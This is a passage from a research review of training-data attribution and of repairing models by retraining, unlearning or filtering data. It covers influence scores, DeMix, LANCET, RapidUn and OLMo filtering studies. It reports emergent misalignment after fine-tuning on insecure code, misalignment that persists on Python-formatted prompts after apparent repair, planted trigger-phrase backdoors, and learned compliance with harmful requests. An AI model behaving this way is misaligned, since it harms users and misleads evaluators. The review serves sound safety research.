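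They then tested whether the scores still predicted changes in test loss. In each run they picked 32 training examples and 16 test examples, slightly lowered the weight of one training example and continued training from a checkpoint. At every step they compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. For BERT, over 25 runs, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, over nine runs, it peaked at only about 0.3 with TracIn and faded more slowly. The correlation also faded for T5 and a vision transformer, and using three checkpoints instead of one didn't help.

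Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores predict the effect of a few more training steps, which can be enough to correct a wrong answer, but not the result of full retraining. Their test was demanding because slightly reweighting one example has a tiny effect that later training can easily outweigh. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 held after 30,000 steps of retraining, but they used a far smaller network and tested only the most influential images. Deleting a large group of suspect examples has a bigger effect than reweighting one, so scores that fail for single examples may still identify a useful group.

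Recent work has traced some of the error to a cause that is easier to avoid. Formulas that follow the training path usually assume the model was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps. Most modern models are trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with the true effect of removing an example, which they measured by leaving it out of one step and repeating the rest of the run. The numbers below are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

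| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The right formula roughly doubles the correlation in these cases, but only to 0.28, which is still poor. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. In small digit classifiers, rankings were almost perfect for examples used just before the end of training, which fits what Schioppa and colleagues found. Deng, Hu and colleagues also give a formula that estimates each score's error without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors, though again only in digit classifiers.

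### Which faults the scores catch

An accurate influence score can still fail to reveal a fault in the data. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* planted faults in three image datasets and three tabular ones, usually in 10% of the training examples, and compared four ways of summarising TracIn scores. Self-influence, an example's effect on its own loss, was best at finding randomly wrong labels. It did worse when few labels were wrong or when all the wrong labels were in one class. Adding up an example's influence on all the validation examples worked worst, because positive and negative effects cancelled out.

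None of the four could reliably find anomalies. For example, the researchers planted clothing pictures among handwritten digits and gave all the clothing pictures the same digit label. The model learned to classify such pictures with 100% accuracy, and the planted pictures' scores looked like those of clean data. Examples from a rare class were also hard to find in tables with more than two classes. But in one of these tables, self-influence found all of them when the researchers used scores from only the first round of training instead of adding up scores over the whole run.

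*DeMix* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss of information by keeping a list of each training example's influence on every validation example. Different faults produce different patterns in these lists. A wrong label damages predictions for similar examples with correct labels, while a corrupted input has little effect on any validation example. An example that goes against a misleading correlation strongly affects only the few validation examples from its own group. DeMix adds known faults to clean data, trains a classifier on the resulting lists and uses it to identify faults in the real dataset.

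Across 11 tasks, DeMix's F1 score was on average 23% higher than that of earlier methods. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are faulty with the share of faulty examples that are flagged. On 1.3 million film ratings, DeMix scored 82% and took 35 minutes, while a method that averages the influence values scored 60% and took 32. DeMix also did better on naturally occurring faults, scoring 72% against 56% on a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour correlates with gender. However, the examples flagged for this kind of fault, such as blond men, are rare but correct, so deleting them would strengthen the correlation.

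DeMix's gains were modest on preference data for a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. For examples with several faults, it scored only 19%, against 16% for the earlier method. Deng, Shen and colleagues suggest that influence estimates are less accurate for large models and that deleting or replacing a few words in a response has too little effect to detect.

### Repeated facts and misleading matches

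Training text for language models often states the same fact in many documents, while other documents use similar wording without stating it. To measure how this affects attribution, Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that ranked in the top N.

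With one document per fact, recall was about 0.9 for TRAK, a method that compresses gradients to save memory, and 0.70 for EK-FAC. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Adding documents that imitated the test question but were about a different function cut TRAK's recall to nearly zero and lowered EK-FAC's. On a harder task with invented sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout, but the invented names made keyword search unusually easy.

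The researchers found that only a few tokens in each document contained the evidence, and that averaging over the whole document obscured them. The usual loss made this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, the token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p. A token that the model has learned to predict with 99% confidence counts for only a hundredth of its full weight, even if it contains the fact in question. Using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of log p removes this factor.

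A method that simply multiplies gradients had a recall of 0.01 when there were 50 documents per invented fact and imitations were present. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Log-odds also helped on a separate benchmark of real facts, in which the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how far accuracy fell. Log-odds increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. All the test answers on the invented facts were single tokens, so it is unclear how much the changes would help with a long answer that is wrong in tone or reasoning.

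Developers working with real data don't know in advance which training examples caused an error, and different methods often identify different ones. *LoRIF* (2026) compared two gradient methods on 1,000 queries for each of two language models. The methods ranked the same training example first for only 27% of queries to OLMo-3-7B and 32% of queries to Apertus-70B. When they disagree, both could be right, since a model may learn the same thing from many documents. In that case, neither top example is likely to be the sole cause of an error.

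## Can a trained model be corrected without retraining it?

A developer can often correct a known error by training the existing model for a few more steps on well-chosen examples. This takes far less compute than retraining, and influence scores predict its effect better than they predict the effect of a full rerun. Starting from the existing model also avoids the negative flips that retraining from scratch causes even on unchanged data.

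Short repairs work well on the failures developers used to design them. There is less evidence that they fix other cases of the same error, and some repairs to language models have only hidden the error.

### Training further on helpful examples

*FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) used influence functions to choose which examples from a model's training data to train it on again. The model had been trained on MultiNLI, a set of about 390,000 sentence pairs, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often predict that one sentence follows from the other whenever the two share most of their words. The HANS challenge set contains pairs that expose this shortcut, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge", where the first does not imply the second.

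The researchers picked a few HANS pairs as anchors and looked for the MultiNLI examples that most reduced the model's loss on those anchors. They took gradient steps on those examples, then repeated the procedure several times. This was practical only because they had cut the time for one influence search from over two hours to about a minute and a half, mainly by scoring only the training examples most similar to the anchor.

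Accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8% on average. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.6%, which is roughly the margin over a simpler repair that trains the model directly on the anchors. The influence ranking mattered, since random MultiNLI examples helped less than the chosen ones and examples with harmful scores lowered accuracy. When the method selected new examples from the HANS training set, the gain was 5.9%.

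The gains were uneven. On the HANS pairs that test word overlap most directly, the loss fell but accuracy did not improve, because the probabilities shifted toward the correct answers but not enough to change the model's predictions. On a set of Amazon reviews that differed from the training data, training on helpful examples or on the anchors had little effect. Guo and colleagues suspected that their anchors did not represent the test reviews well. HANS accuracy does not measure how many ordinary MultiNLI answers the extra steps turned from right to wrong.

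### Relabelling the examples behind one error

Schioppa and colleagues measured both success and damage in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They corrected one wrong prediction at a time by adding a batch B of 50 influential examples to the usual training loss:

L(θ) + ε · ℓ_B(θ)

The weight ε ranged from zero to a level at which the influential examples made up slightly more than half of each training batch. The repair had at most 50 steps to correct the prediction.

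Suppose the model wrongly classifies a film review as negative. Proponents-correction takes the 50 training reviews that most support this answer and relabels them as positive. Opponents-tuning takes the 50 reviews that most oppose it and trains on them with their labels unchanged. As a baseline, the researchers relabelled random negative reviews as positive. They also checked whether the model retained its performance on 50 held-out examples.

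On SST2, a set of film reviews, both methods corrected far more errors than the baseline. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, proponents-correction raised the success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps. Opponents-tuning did not work there, because only 54% of the opponents had the right label. An example that opposes "negative" is usually positive when there are only two classes, but with ten classes, an example that opposes "cat" could be a dog, a frog or a ship. Training on it pushes the model away from "cat" without pushing it towards the right answer.

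Both datasets were largely clean, so proponents-correction mostly changed right labels to wrong ones. The experiment therefore tested whether changing the labels of influential examples is an efficient way to change an answer. A developer who copied it exactly would add errors to the training data.

A smaller test came closer to real debugging. In a noisy collection of Wikipedia comments, Schioppa and colleagues found 14 misclassified comments that each had a highly influential training example with an apparently wrong label. The model classified "Agreed. This is dumb." as toxic, for example, and a similar training comment, "Yeah i no it sucks.", was labeled toxic. Correcting the label and training the model on that example fixed the prediction in an average of three steps and left 98.1% of other predictions unchanged. When the researchers swapped the training examples between errors, the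 fix took 5.1 steps and left 96.3% unchanged. Using the right example therefore roughly halved the number of changed predictions, but the test covered only 14 hand-picked cases.

They left a thorough study of the trade-off between fixing errors and preserving overall performance to future work. They also warned that a repair could introduce new errors if the model overfits to misleading patterns in the influential examples.

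### Erasing the effect of harmful examples

Tanno, Nori and colleagues (2022) repaired a whole set of failures at once in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*. Their method finds the training examples that conflict with the right answers, then makes the model forget them.

To find the examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on the failures with their correct labels, then checks which training examples the copy fits worse than before. The score of training example z is

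r(z) = log p(z | θ̂) − log p(z | θ_F)

where θ̂ are the original parameters, θ_F are those of the copy, and p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. If this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. In Alice's case, a copy that had learned to call the small car a vehicle would give less probability to the "animal" labels on the five similar cars, so those five would score high. One short training run is enough to score the whole dataset.

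To erase the harmful set C, the developer goes back to the original model and looks for parameters that minimise

log p(C | θ) + (N/2) · Σ F_j · (θ_j − θ̂_j)²

where N is the number of training examples. The first term falls as the labels in C become less likely. On its own it could fall forever, and the model would forget everything else along the way. The second term prevents this. It is the elastic weight consolidation penalty, which comes from research on teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones. F_j is the Fisher information of parameter j, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to that parameter. If F is 4 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, moving the sensitive one costs 400 times as much as moving the other by the same amount. The repair therefore makes most of its changes where other predictions depend on them least. The same penalty holds the copy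 in place during the search for harmful examples.

The researchers divided their test inputs into three groups. They used half of the misclassified inputs, the query failures, to find harmful examples, and the other half, the held-out failures, to check whether the repair fixed similar errors. The third group was the inputs that the original model had classified correctly, so any error on them after the repair was a negative flip.

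They began by swapping labels between similar classes in two image datasets, such as 1s and 7s or cats and dogs. Their ranking found the wrong labels sooner than earlier influence methods. When they fine-tuned the model without the top-ranked examples, accuracy rose on both groups of failures and did not fall on the remaining inputs. On handwritten digits, removing about 1,000 of the 3,000 training examples fixed more failures than removing only the mislabeled ones.

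Another experiment added random noise to about 12% of the training pictures. The ranking mostly selected ambiguous pictures, such as badly formed digits and close-ups of vehicles, rather than the noisy ones. Removing the ambiguous pictures fixed more failures than removing the noisy ones. A developer who deletes whatever looks damaged may therefore miss the examples that cause the errors.

To test the erasing stage separately, Tanno and colleagues made the model forget the top-ranked 15% of examples under many settings. They plotted accuracy on the failures against accuracy on the remaining inputs and compared their method with a Newton update, which removes the examples' estimated effect in a single step. On the digits, their method had a considerably better trade-off. On CIFAR-10, its best accuracy on the failures was 5% higher than the Newton update's, while its best accuracy on the remaining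 inputs was less than 1% lower. These best results may come from different settings, so they don't show which method corrects more failures for the same loss of accuracy on the remaining inputs.

Forgetting 15% of the training data also removes much that is useful. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair* that the examples flagged by such methods can contain both beneficial and harmful information. For example, a photograph of a cat labeled "dog" is still a good picture of a cat. They try to keep the useful part instead of erasing the whole example.

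### From small classifiers to language models

These experiments support the idea that a few steps on influential examples can correct an error faster than the same number on random ones. They are much weaker evidence of how large the side effects would be in a language model. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so the developer always knows what to change a wrong label to, but a chat response has no single correct replacement. The problem that made opponents-tuning fail with ten classes also gets worse when the model can give countless other bad answers.

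The top-ranked examples may not contain the fault either. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type language models on controlled splits of the data to check whether influential examples have the property in question, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. The examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property, so editing those would not correct the fault directly.

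LANCET is the closest language-model counterpart to the classifier repairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*. They mixed 1,890 unsafe responses into 39,819 safe ones, trained the model on the mixture and collected 92 prompts on which it had become more harmful. LANCET scores the training examples by their influence on these failures. It then trains the model to be less likely to give the responses that encouraged the failures and more likely to give those that discouraged them. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on uninfluential examples close to what they were before the correction.

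The comparison included a model retrained without the unsafe data, which is what a perfect clean-up would produce. It also included SFT and DPO on corrected responses to the known failures, mixed with older training data to limit forgetting. Another baseline was plain gradient ascent, which makes bad examples less likely but does nothing to preserve the model's other behavior. Automatic graders scored all responses from 0 to 1.

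| Model | Harmfulness, known failures | Harmfulness, new prompts | Helpfulness, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Retrained without unsafe data | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| SFT on corrected responses | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| DPO on corrected responses | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| LANCET | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

SFT and DPO made the model much less harmful on the known failures but hardly changed it on new prompts. In a test of the known failures alone, DPO would have looked almost as good as retraining. LANCET reduced harmfulness on both the known failures and new prompts. On new prompts, it beat the retrained model by about as much as results vary between runs, but it beat SFT and DPO by much more. Gradient ascent had the lowest harmfulness only because the model's output had become chaotic.

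The results were similar on two other datasets with Llama 2 7B and OPT 2.7B. LANCET's harmfulness scores were within 0.01 of the retrained models' scores in all four combinations of model and dataset. However, the unsafe examples were planted, and average helpfulness can stay the same while many individual answers change.

LANCET also worked better on new prompts when it scored training examples against groups of similar failures. Harmfulness on new prompts was 0.59 with groups and 0.66 with single failures, although single failures gave slightly lower harmfulness on the known failures. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so an example that teaches one kind of crime can make advice about another kind less likely. Such an example looks beneficial when scored against a single failure. Grouping the failures removed most of these mistakes.

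LANCET needs the original training data, which a developer may no longer have. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, assume only a small set of bad examples and about three times as many good ones. They leave the model's own parameters fixed and train LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters, to minimise

L_good − α · L_bad

where α sets how strongly the model should forget. Each example has its own weight, based on influence. A bad example counts for more if it affects other bad examples strongly, and for less if it also supports the good ones.

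In RapidUn's main test, about a tenth of the training examples contained a trigger phrase and a response of science-fiction nonsense. On Llama 3 8B, RapidUn suppressed the nonsense better than three other unlearning methods, including for variants of the trigger phrases. In one setting it was 77 times faster than retraining adapters on the clean data. A planted trigger is easy to unlearn, though, because it has little in common with the behaviour the developer wants to keep. A model that is too agreeable with users would be harder to repair, since many of its good answers also agree with them.

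Another way to limit the damage is to change less of the model. At each training step, *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) finds the block of layers with the largest gradient on the faulty examples and updates only that block. In models of 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters, it reduced toxic output 43.6% more than DPO did, with 46% less disruption to general performance. Choosing the block again at each step worked better than choosing it once at the start. But Imtiaz and colleagues measured general performance by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text, and a model can keep its perplexity while losing answers that users rely on. In the paper's experiments, stronger repairs also tended to reduce general performance more, regardless of the technique.

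### Repairs that hide the error

Some broad faults in language models seem to disappear after very little further training. One is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that further fine-tuning on a small number of correct responses suppressed the misalignment, even when those responses came from a different field than the bad examples. The paper cautions that this doesn't extend to every kind of misbehaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, where misaligned answers fell sharply within five training steps (40 examples).

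Those results depend on which questions the researchers asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models could pass the standard tests for emergent misalignment. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, the models gave some misaligned answers even after 10,000 good examples.

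A related experiment shows how much a standard test can miss. The researchers mixed the good conversations with the insecure code in a single round of fine-tuning. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions with the Python format. The good examples lowered the rate of bad answers in both cases, but they taught the model to behave well mainly on prompts that look like those examples.

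A failure set made up only of user complaints could miss the same errors as the standard questions. To reduce this risk, the developer can write test prompts that share the format, topic and wording of the suspect training examples. If the target error returns on those prompts, the repair has only changed when the model makes the error.

The number of fine-tuning steps also matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models that trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned on unrelated questions. Stopping at step 8 avoided the misalignment and kept their performance on the coding task. A repair is also fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, though the experiment did not test one. It therefore makes sense to save the model every few steps and keep the earliest version that fixes enough of the held-out failures.

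A repair's side effects can be as easy to miss as the original error. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning that suppressed its knowledge of Harry Potter. The two versions barely differed on questions about the model's persona or on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But the fine-tuned version gave vaguer and less accurate answers, and sometimes left blanks, when asked to complete a text about a person or thing. The effect was mild, but a regression test without such prompts would have missed it. The test set for a repair therefore needs extra examples of correct answers on topics close to the target error, such as other fictional characters in this case.

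## Does removing the suspect examples and retraining remove the error?

Deleting the suspect examples and training again is the most direct repair. It also tests the attribution, because the error should shrink if those examples caused it. In language models, the results range from complete removal of the error to no more effect than deleting examples at random.

Two studies of the open OLMo models had conflicting results. Goodfire removed 8% of the preference pairs used to train OLMo 2, which cut a safety lapse by 63%. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported a similar experiment on supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 3. For each of seven behaviours, they removed up to 25% of the examples. Only one behaviour clearly fell more than it did when examples were removed at random.

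That one behaviour was refusal of harmful requests, which Goodfire was also repairing. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, but it is unclear why refusal differs from the other six behaviours.

### Seven behaviours of an OLMo 3 model

Rosser and Lee trained low-rank (LoRA) adapters on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoint that precedes SFT, using a 1% sample of the SFT data (about 25,000 examples), and looked for behaviours that became more common. Besides refusal, they chose bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, liberal-leaning answers, answers that favour the Chinese government's positions, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

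For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with a probe, a language-model judge, a method based on activation shifts and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the adapters and scored the new model's answers to 100 questions. As a baseline, they removed the same number of examples at random and retrained.

Refusal fell clearly, and the probe and the judge worked best. Rosser and Lee then trained a model only on coding problems. It refused no more often than the starting checkpoint, but refusals returned when they added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Since removing these examples reduced refusal and adding them increased it, they very likely cause it.

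The only other apparent success came from removing the probe's top examples for ethical frameworks, which reduced mentions of those frameworks. But the retrained model had failed to become a proper assistant and scored like the starting checkpoint on every behaviour. A developer who measured only the target error would have missed this failure.

The most surprising result is that removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 50 examples (0.2%) contain wording of this kind. The judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference and hedging, so it may have missed some of those 50. Deleting them with a keyword search would be a cleaner test.

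Removal can be tested on bold formatting because software can find it without any attribution method. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training data, and the share of answers containing bold text did not fall. A reader's quick replication got a different result. Removing the bold did help, provided that the removal covered the right examples and not just the coding data. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the starting checkpoint's answers, whereas the original figures were 29% before SFT and 96% after it. If 69% is right, SFT added only 27 percentage points, and most of the bolding was already there. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle mistakes and that its questions may have differed from the original ones.

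The coding-only model provides stronger evidence against filtering, because removing suspect examples cannot remove a behaviour that training on unrelated examples also produces. Its training data contained no political questions or distressed users, but it still gave liberal-leaning answers and presented both sides. It also used bold text and validated feelings, though less often than after training on the full sample.

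These results come from a simplified version of the real training process. The adapted model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, against 98% for the published OLMo 3 model, so a change in a behaviour score can reflect how well the model acts as an assistant rather than the behaviour being tested. The tests also used only 100 questions per behaviour, too few to detect small effects. A reader objected that the post's title was too broad, and the researchers agreed that their findings don't apply to pretraining.

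### The same filters with a known source

Rosser and Lee checked that their filters could work at all by deliberately introducing a fault. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which caused emergent misalignment. They then used each method to remove the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
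|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge used the same instructions as in the main experiment, apart from the description of the behaviour, so a bad judge alone does not explain the failures in that experiment. But this task was much easier, because half the data was bad, all the bad data came from one recognisable source, and the researchers could delete half the dataset.

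The number of bad examples left behind doesn't fully explain the results. The activation method left more of them than EK-FAC did (1,942 against 1,751), but the model retrained on its filtered data gave half as many misaligned answers. Either some bad examples matter much more than others, or the rate of misaligned answers varies a lot between training runs.

The probe's 2.65% may also overstate how well the probe worked. After its filtering, 24% of the remaining data was bad financial advice. Like the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on data containing 20% insecure code, the probe-filtered model might do well on ordinary questions but fail on those that resemble the bad data. This is less of a worry for the judge, which left only 163 bad examples.

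### A safety lapse in preference data

Goodfire researchers Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a fault that nobody had planted. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests. The preference data consisted of 378,000 pairs of responses written by 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the one with the highest grade became the preferred response.

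The researchers used a probe to rank the preference pairs. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so the labels directly rewarded the error. The researchers tried three changes to the data, retraining from the SFT checkpoint each time.

| Change | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
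| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No noticeable loss in mathematics or instruction following |
| Switch the labels on those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant loss in mathematics |

Removing a pair stops it from training the model to comply, while switching its labels also trains the model to refuse. This explains why switching worked better. It also explains why switching is riskier, because a pair that the probe flagged by mistake now trains the model towards the wrong response. The loss in mathematics grew with the number of switched pairs. Both removal and switching also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, as one would expect from a repair that strengthens refusal. All these tests measured averages, so they don't show how many individual answers went from right to wrong.

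The 84% is not directly comparable with the other figures, because this repair probably removed several times as much data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would involve at least one of the four. The choice of models was also uncertain, since each ranking method picked a different set of four. Still, removing a whole source is attractive when a developer knows where each example came from, because the developer doesn't have to judge every example correctly.

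When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the probe beat both a language-model judge and a gradient method. Scoring the dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient method. Both alternatives beat the probe at the smallest number of removals, so a developer who wants to delete as little as possible might choose one of them over the probe, even if the probe would be the better choice for deleting 8% of the data.

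OLMo 3 had the same kind of fault. According to Ai2 (2026), which develops the OLMo models, preference training improved the model's general abilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance.

Preference data may generally be easier to debug than SFT data, because a bad pair has a fairly specific effect on the model. When the model learns to favour one response over another, whatever the two have in common largely cancels out. SFT instead trains the model on everything about a response at once, including tone, format and the habit of answering like an assistant.

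### Are the attribution scores at fault?

Removal can fail because the method picked the wrong examples. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested for this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checking whether the highest-ranked training example for a harmful answer was one of the 20.

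With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, influence methods picked the right training examples 92.5–95% of the time for Llama 2. With 230 harmless examples, they did so at most 7.3% of the time, below the 8% expected from picking at random. For Mistral, they were right 10–21% of the time. Comparing the activations of the harmful answer with those of each training example identified the right ones at least 96% of the time for both models. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left almost all refusals in place, so the harmful examples had caused the behaviour.

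Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The first concerns the small constant λ that these methods add to the curvature values before dividing by them. In a large model most of the values are far below λ, so the inverse Hessian is roughly

(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ I/λ

where I is the identity matrix. This divides everything by the same number, so the ranking is almost the same as one that ignores curvature. The second reason is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the rankings changed unpredictably from one checkpoint to the next.

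Their third reason is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This argument is weaker because it considers only distance, while influence functions also take direction into account. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, as expected if their parameters had moved at right angles to each other (0.13 × √2 ≈ 0.18).

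The comparison also favoured activations because the harmful answers closely resembled the harmful examples. Similarity would help less with an error caused by missing data, such as the children left out of Koh and Liang's hospital data.

Other studies have found that removing high-scoring examples does change behaviour. *Concept Influence* tested four kinds of bad fine-tuning data, with the bad data making up half of each dataset. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every test.

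The paper also filtered a real collection of human-written conversations, of which 2–3% were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that a simple probe ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Part of this reduction in the "evil" score may come from training on less data, since the score rose with the amount of data. Still, the result shows that a developer can sometimes discard most of an SFT dataset without losing the ability it was meant to teach.

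So bad scores can explain some failures, especially where faulty examples are a small minority, but not why the coding-only model showed most of the same behaviours, because that case involved no ranking.

### How many examples are enough to teach a behaviour?

A common explanation for the conflict is that removal works when a few examples teach a behaviour and fails when many examples across the data teach it. Knowing how many examples a model needs to learn a behaviour would help test this explanation.

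In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions. They tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove and retrained the model 12 times for each, so their results depend less on chance than those of a single run.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
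|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores clearly carried information, since removing the least influential examples left a higher share of harmful ones and made the model worse. But removing even the best-chosen 20% left most of the misalignment in place, because the examples were redundant. Training on a random 5% of them, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. After a 20% cut, the training set still had 16 times as many bad examples as that 5% sample.

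If N examples teach a behaviour and any k of them are enough, a filter has to catch more than this share of them:

1 − k/N

With k = 295 and N = 5,900, that is 95%. This is only a rough guide, because some examples affect the model more than others. When Paulo and colleagues trained on a tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced one about 20 points lower. Good examples also dilute the bad ones and raise k, which is probably why Rosser and Lee's probe did well even though it caught only 76% of the financial advice.

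The common explanation therefore needs correcting, because removal is easier if few examples in the dataset teach a behaviour but harder if the model needs only a few to learn it. Li and colleagues' 20 harmful examples made Llama 2 comply with about 90% of harmful requests, even when those examples were only 8% of the data. A filter that missed a handful of them might have had no effect. This also fits the earlier *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), which found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept.

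Whether removal works depends on the breadth of the behaviour as well as the number of examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) planted five traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. Each trait was in 5% of the SFT data and 5% of the preference data. For broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed the trait worked less reliably than three methods that keep the data but change what the model learns from it. A formal tone affects almost every word of a response, so it is hard to say which tokens to delete.

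Influence scores computed on one model also transfer imperfectly to another. Paulo and colleagues found that OLMo's own scores worked better for filtering its data than scores from Qwen or Llama models did. In the career-advice data, the rankings of two models could be negatively correlated, while two training runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Cleaning one model's data with scores from another model that needs less compute therefore loses some of the benefit.

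### Behaviours the model had already learned

Training on coding problems made a model present both sides of political issues, which the number of examples can't explain. Rosser and Lee suggest that the starting checkpoint already had these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that any SFT data that makes the model act like an assistant brings them out. Before SFT, OLMo 3 goes through mid-training, which includes instruction-following and reasoning examples similar to the SFT data.

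They tested this by starting the checkpoint's reasoning with the word "Okay", which made it behave more like an assistant without further training. Most of the behaviours became more common, and some became as common as in the fine-tuned model. Bold formatting, validation of feelings and refusal remained less common than in the fine-tuned model, and refusal did not increase at all.

In a second test, responses from the published OLMo 3 model were cut off just before a target behaviour appeared, and both that model and the checkpoint continued them. Of the target behaviours, SFT seemed to have taught only refusal and validation of feelings.

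The researchers also repeated part of the removal experiment on a checkpoint from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on this checkpoint, especially for reducing validation of feelings, and the coding-only model showed fewer of the behaviours. Both results fit the idea that mid-training had taught much of what SFT appeared to teach. But models with lower behaviour scores were often worse assistants too, so some of the improvement may not be real.

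Refusal fits the explanation well. SFT introduced it, it depended on a recognisable set of examples, and removing those examples reduced it. Presenting both sides also fits, because the model did it before SFT. Validation of feelings doesn't fit. SFT taught it and explicit examples were rare, yet removing the top-ranked examples had no effect. Either the filters missed the important examples, or the model learned the behaviour from many warm or deferential responses that don't use the phrase.

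One researcher who commented on the post favoured the second possibility, citing their own earlier experiment in which a hidden preference survived the removal of every example that seemed to convey it. A co-author of the post replied that the remaining examples probably still favoured that preference in ways an expert could spot. The disagreement matters for repair because a better judge could find subtle content, but no judge can pick out a signal spread across the data in ways people can't interpret.

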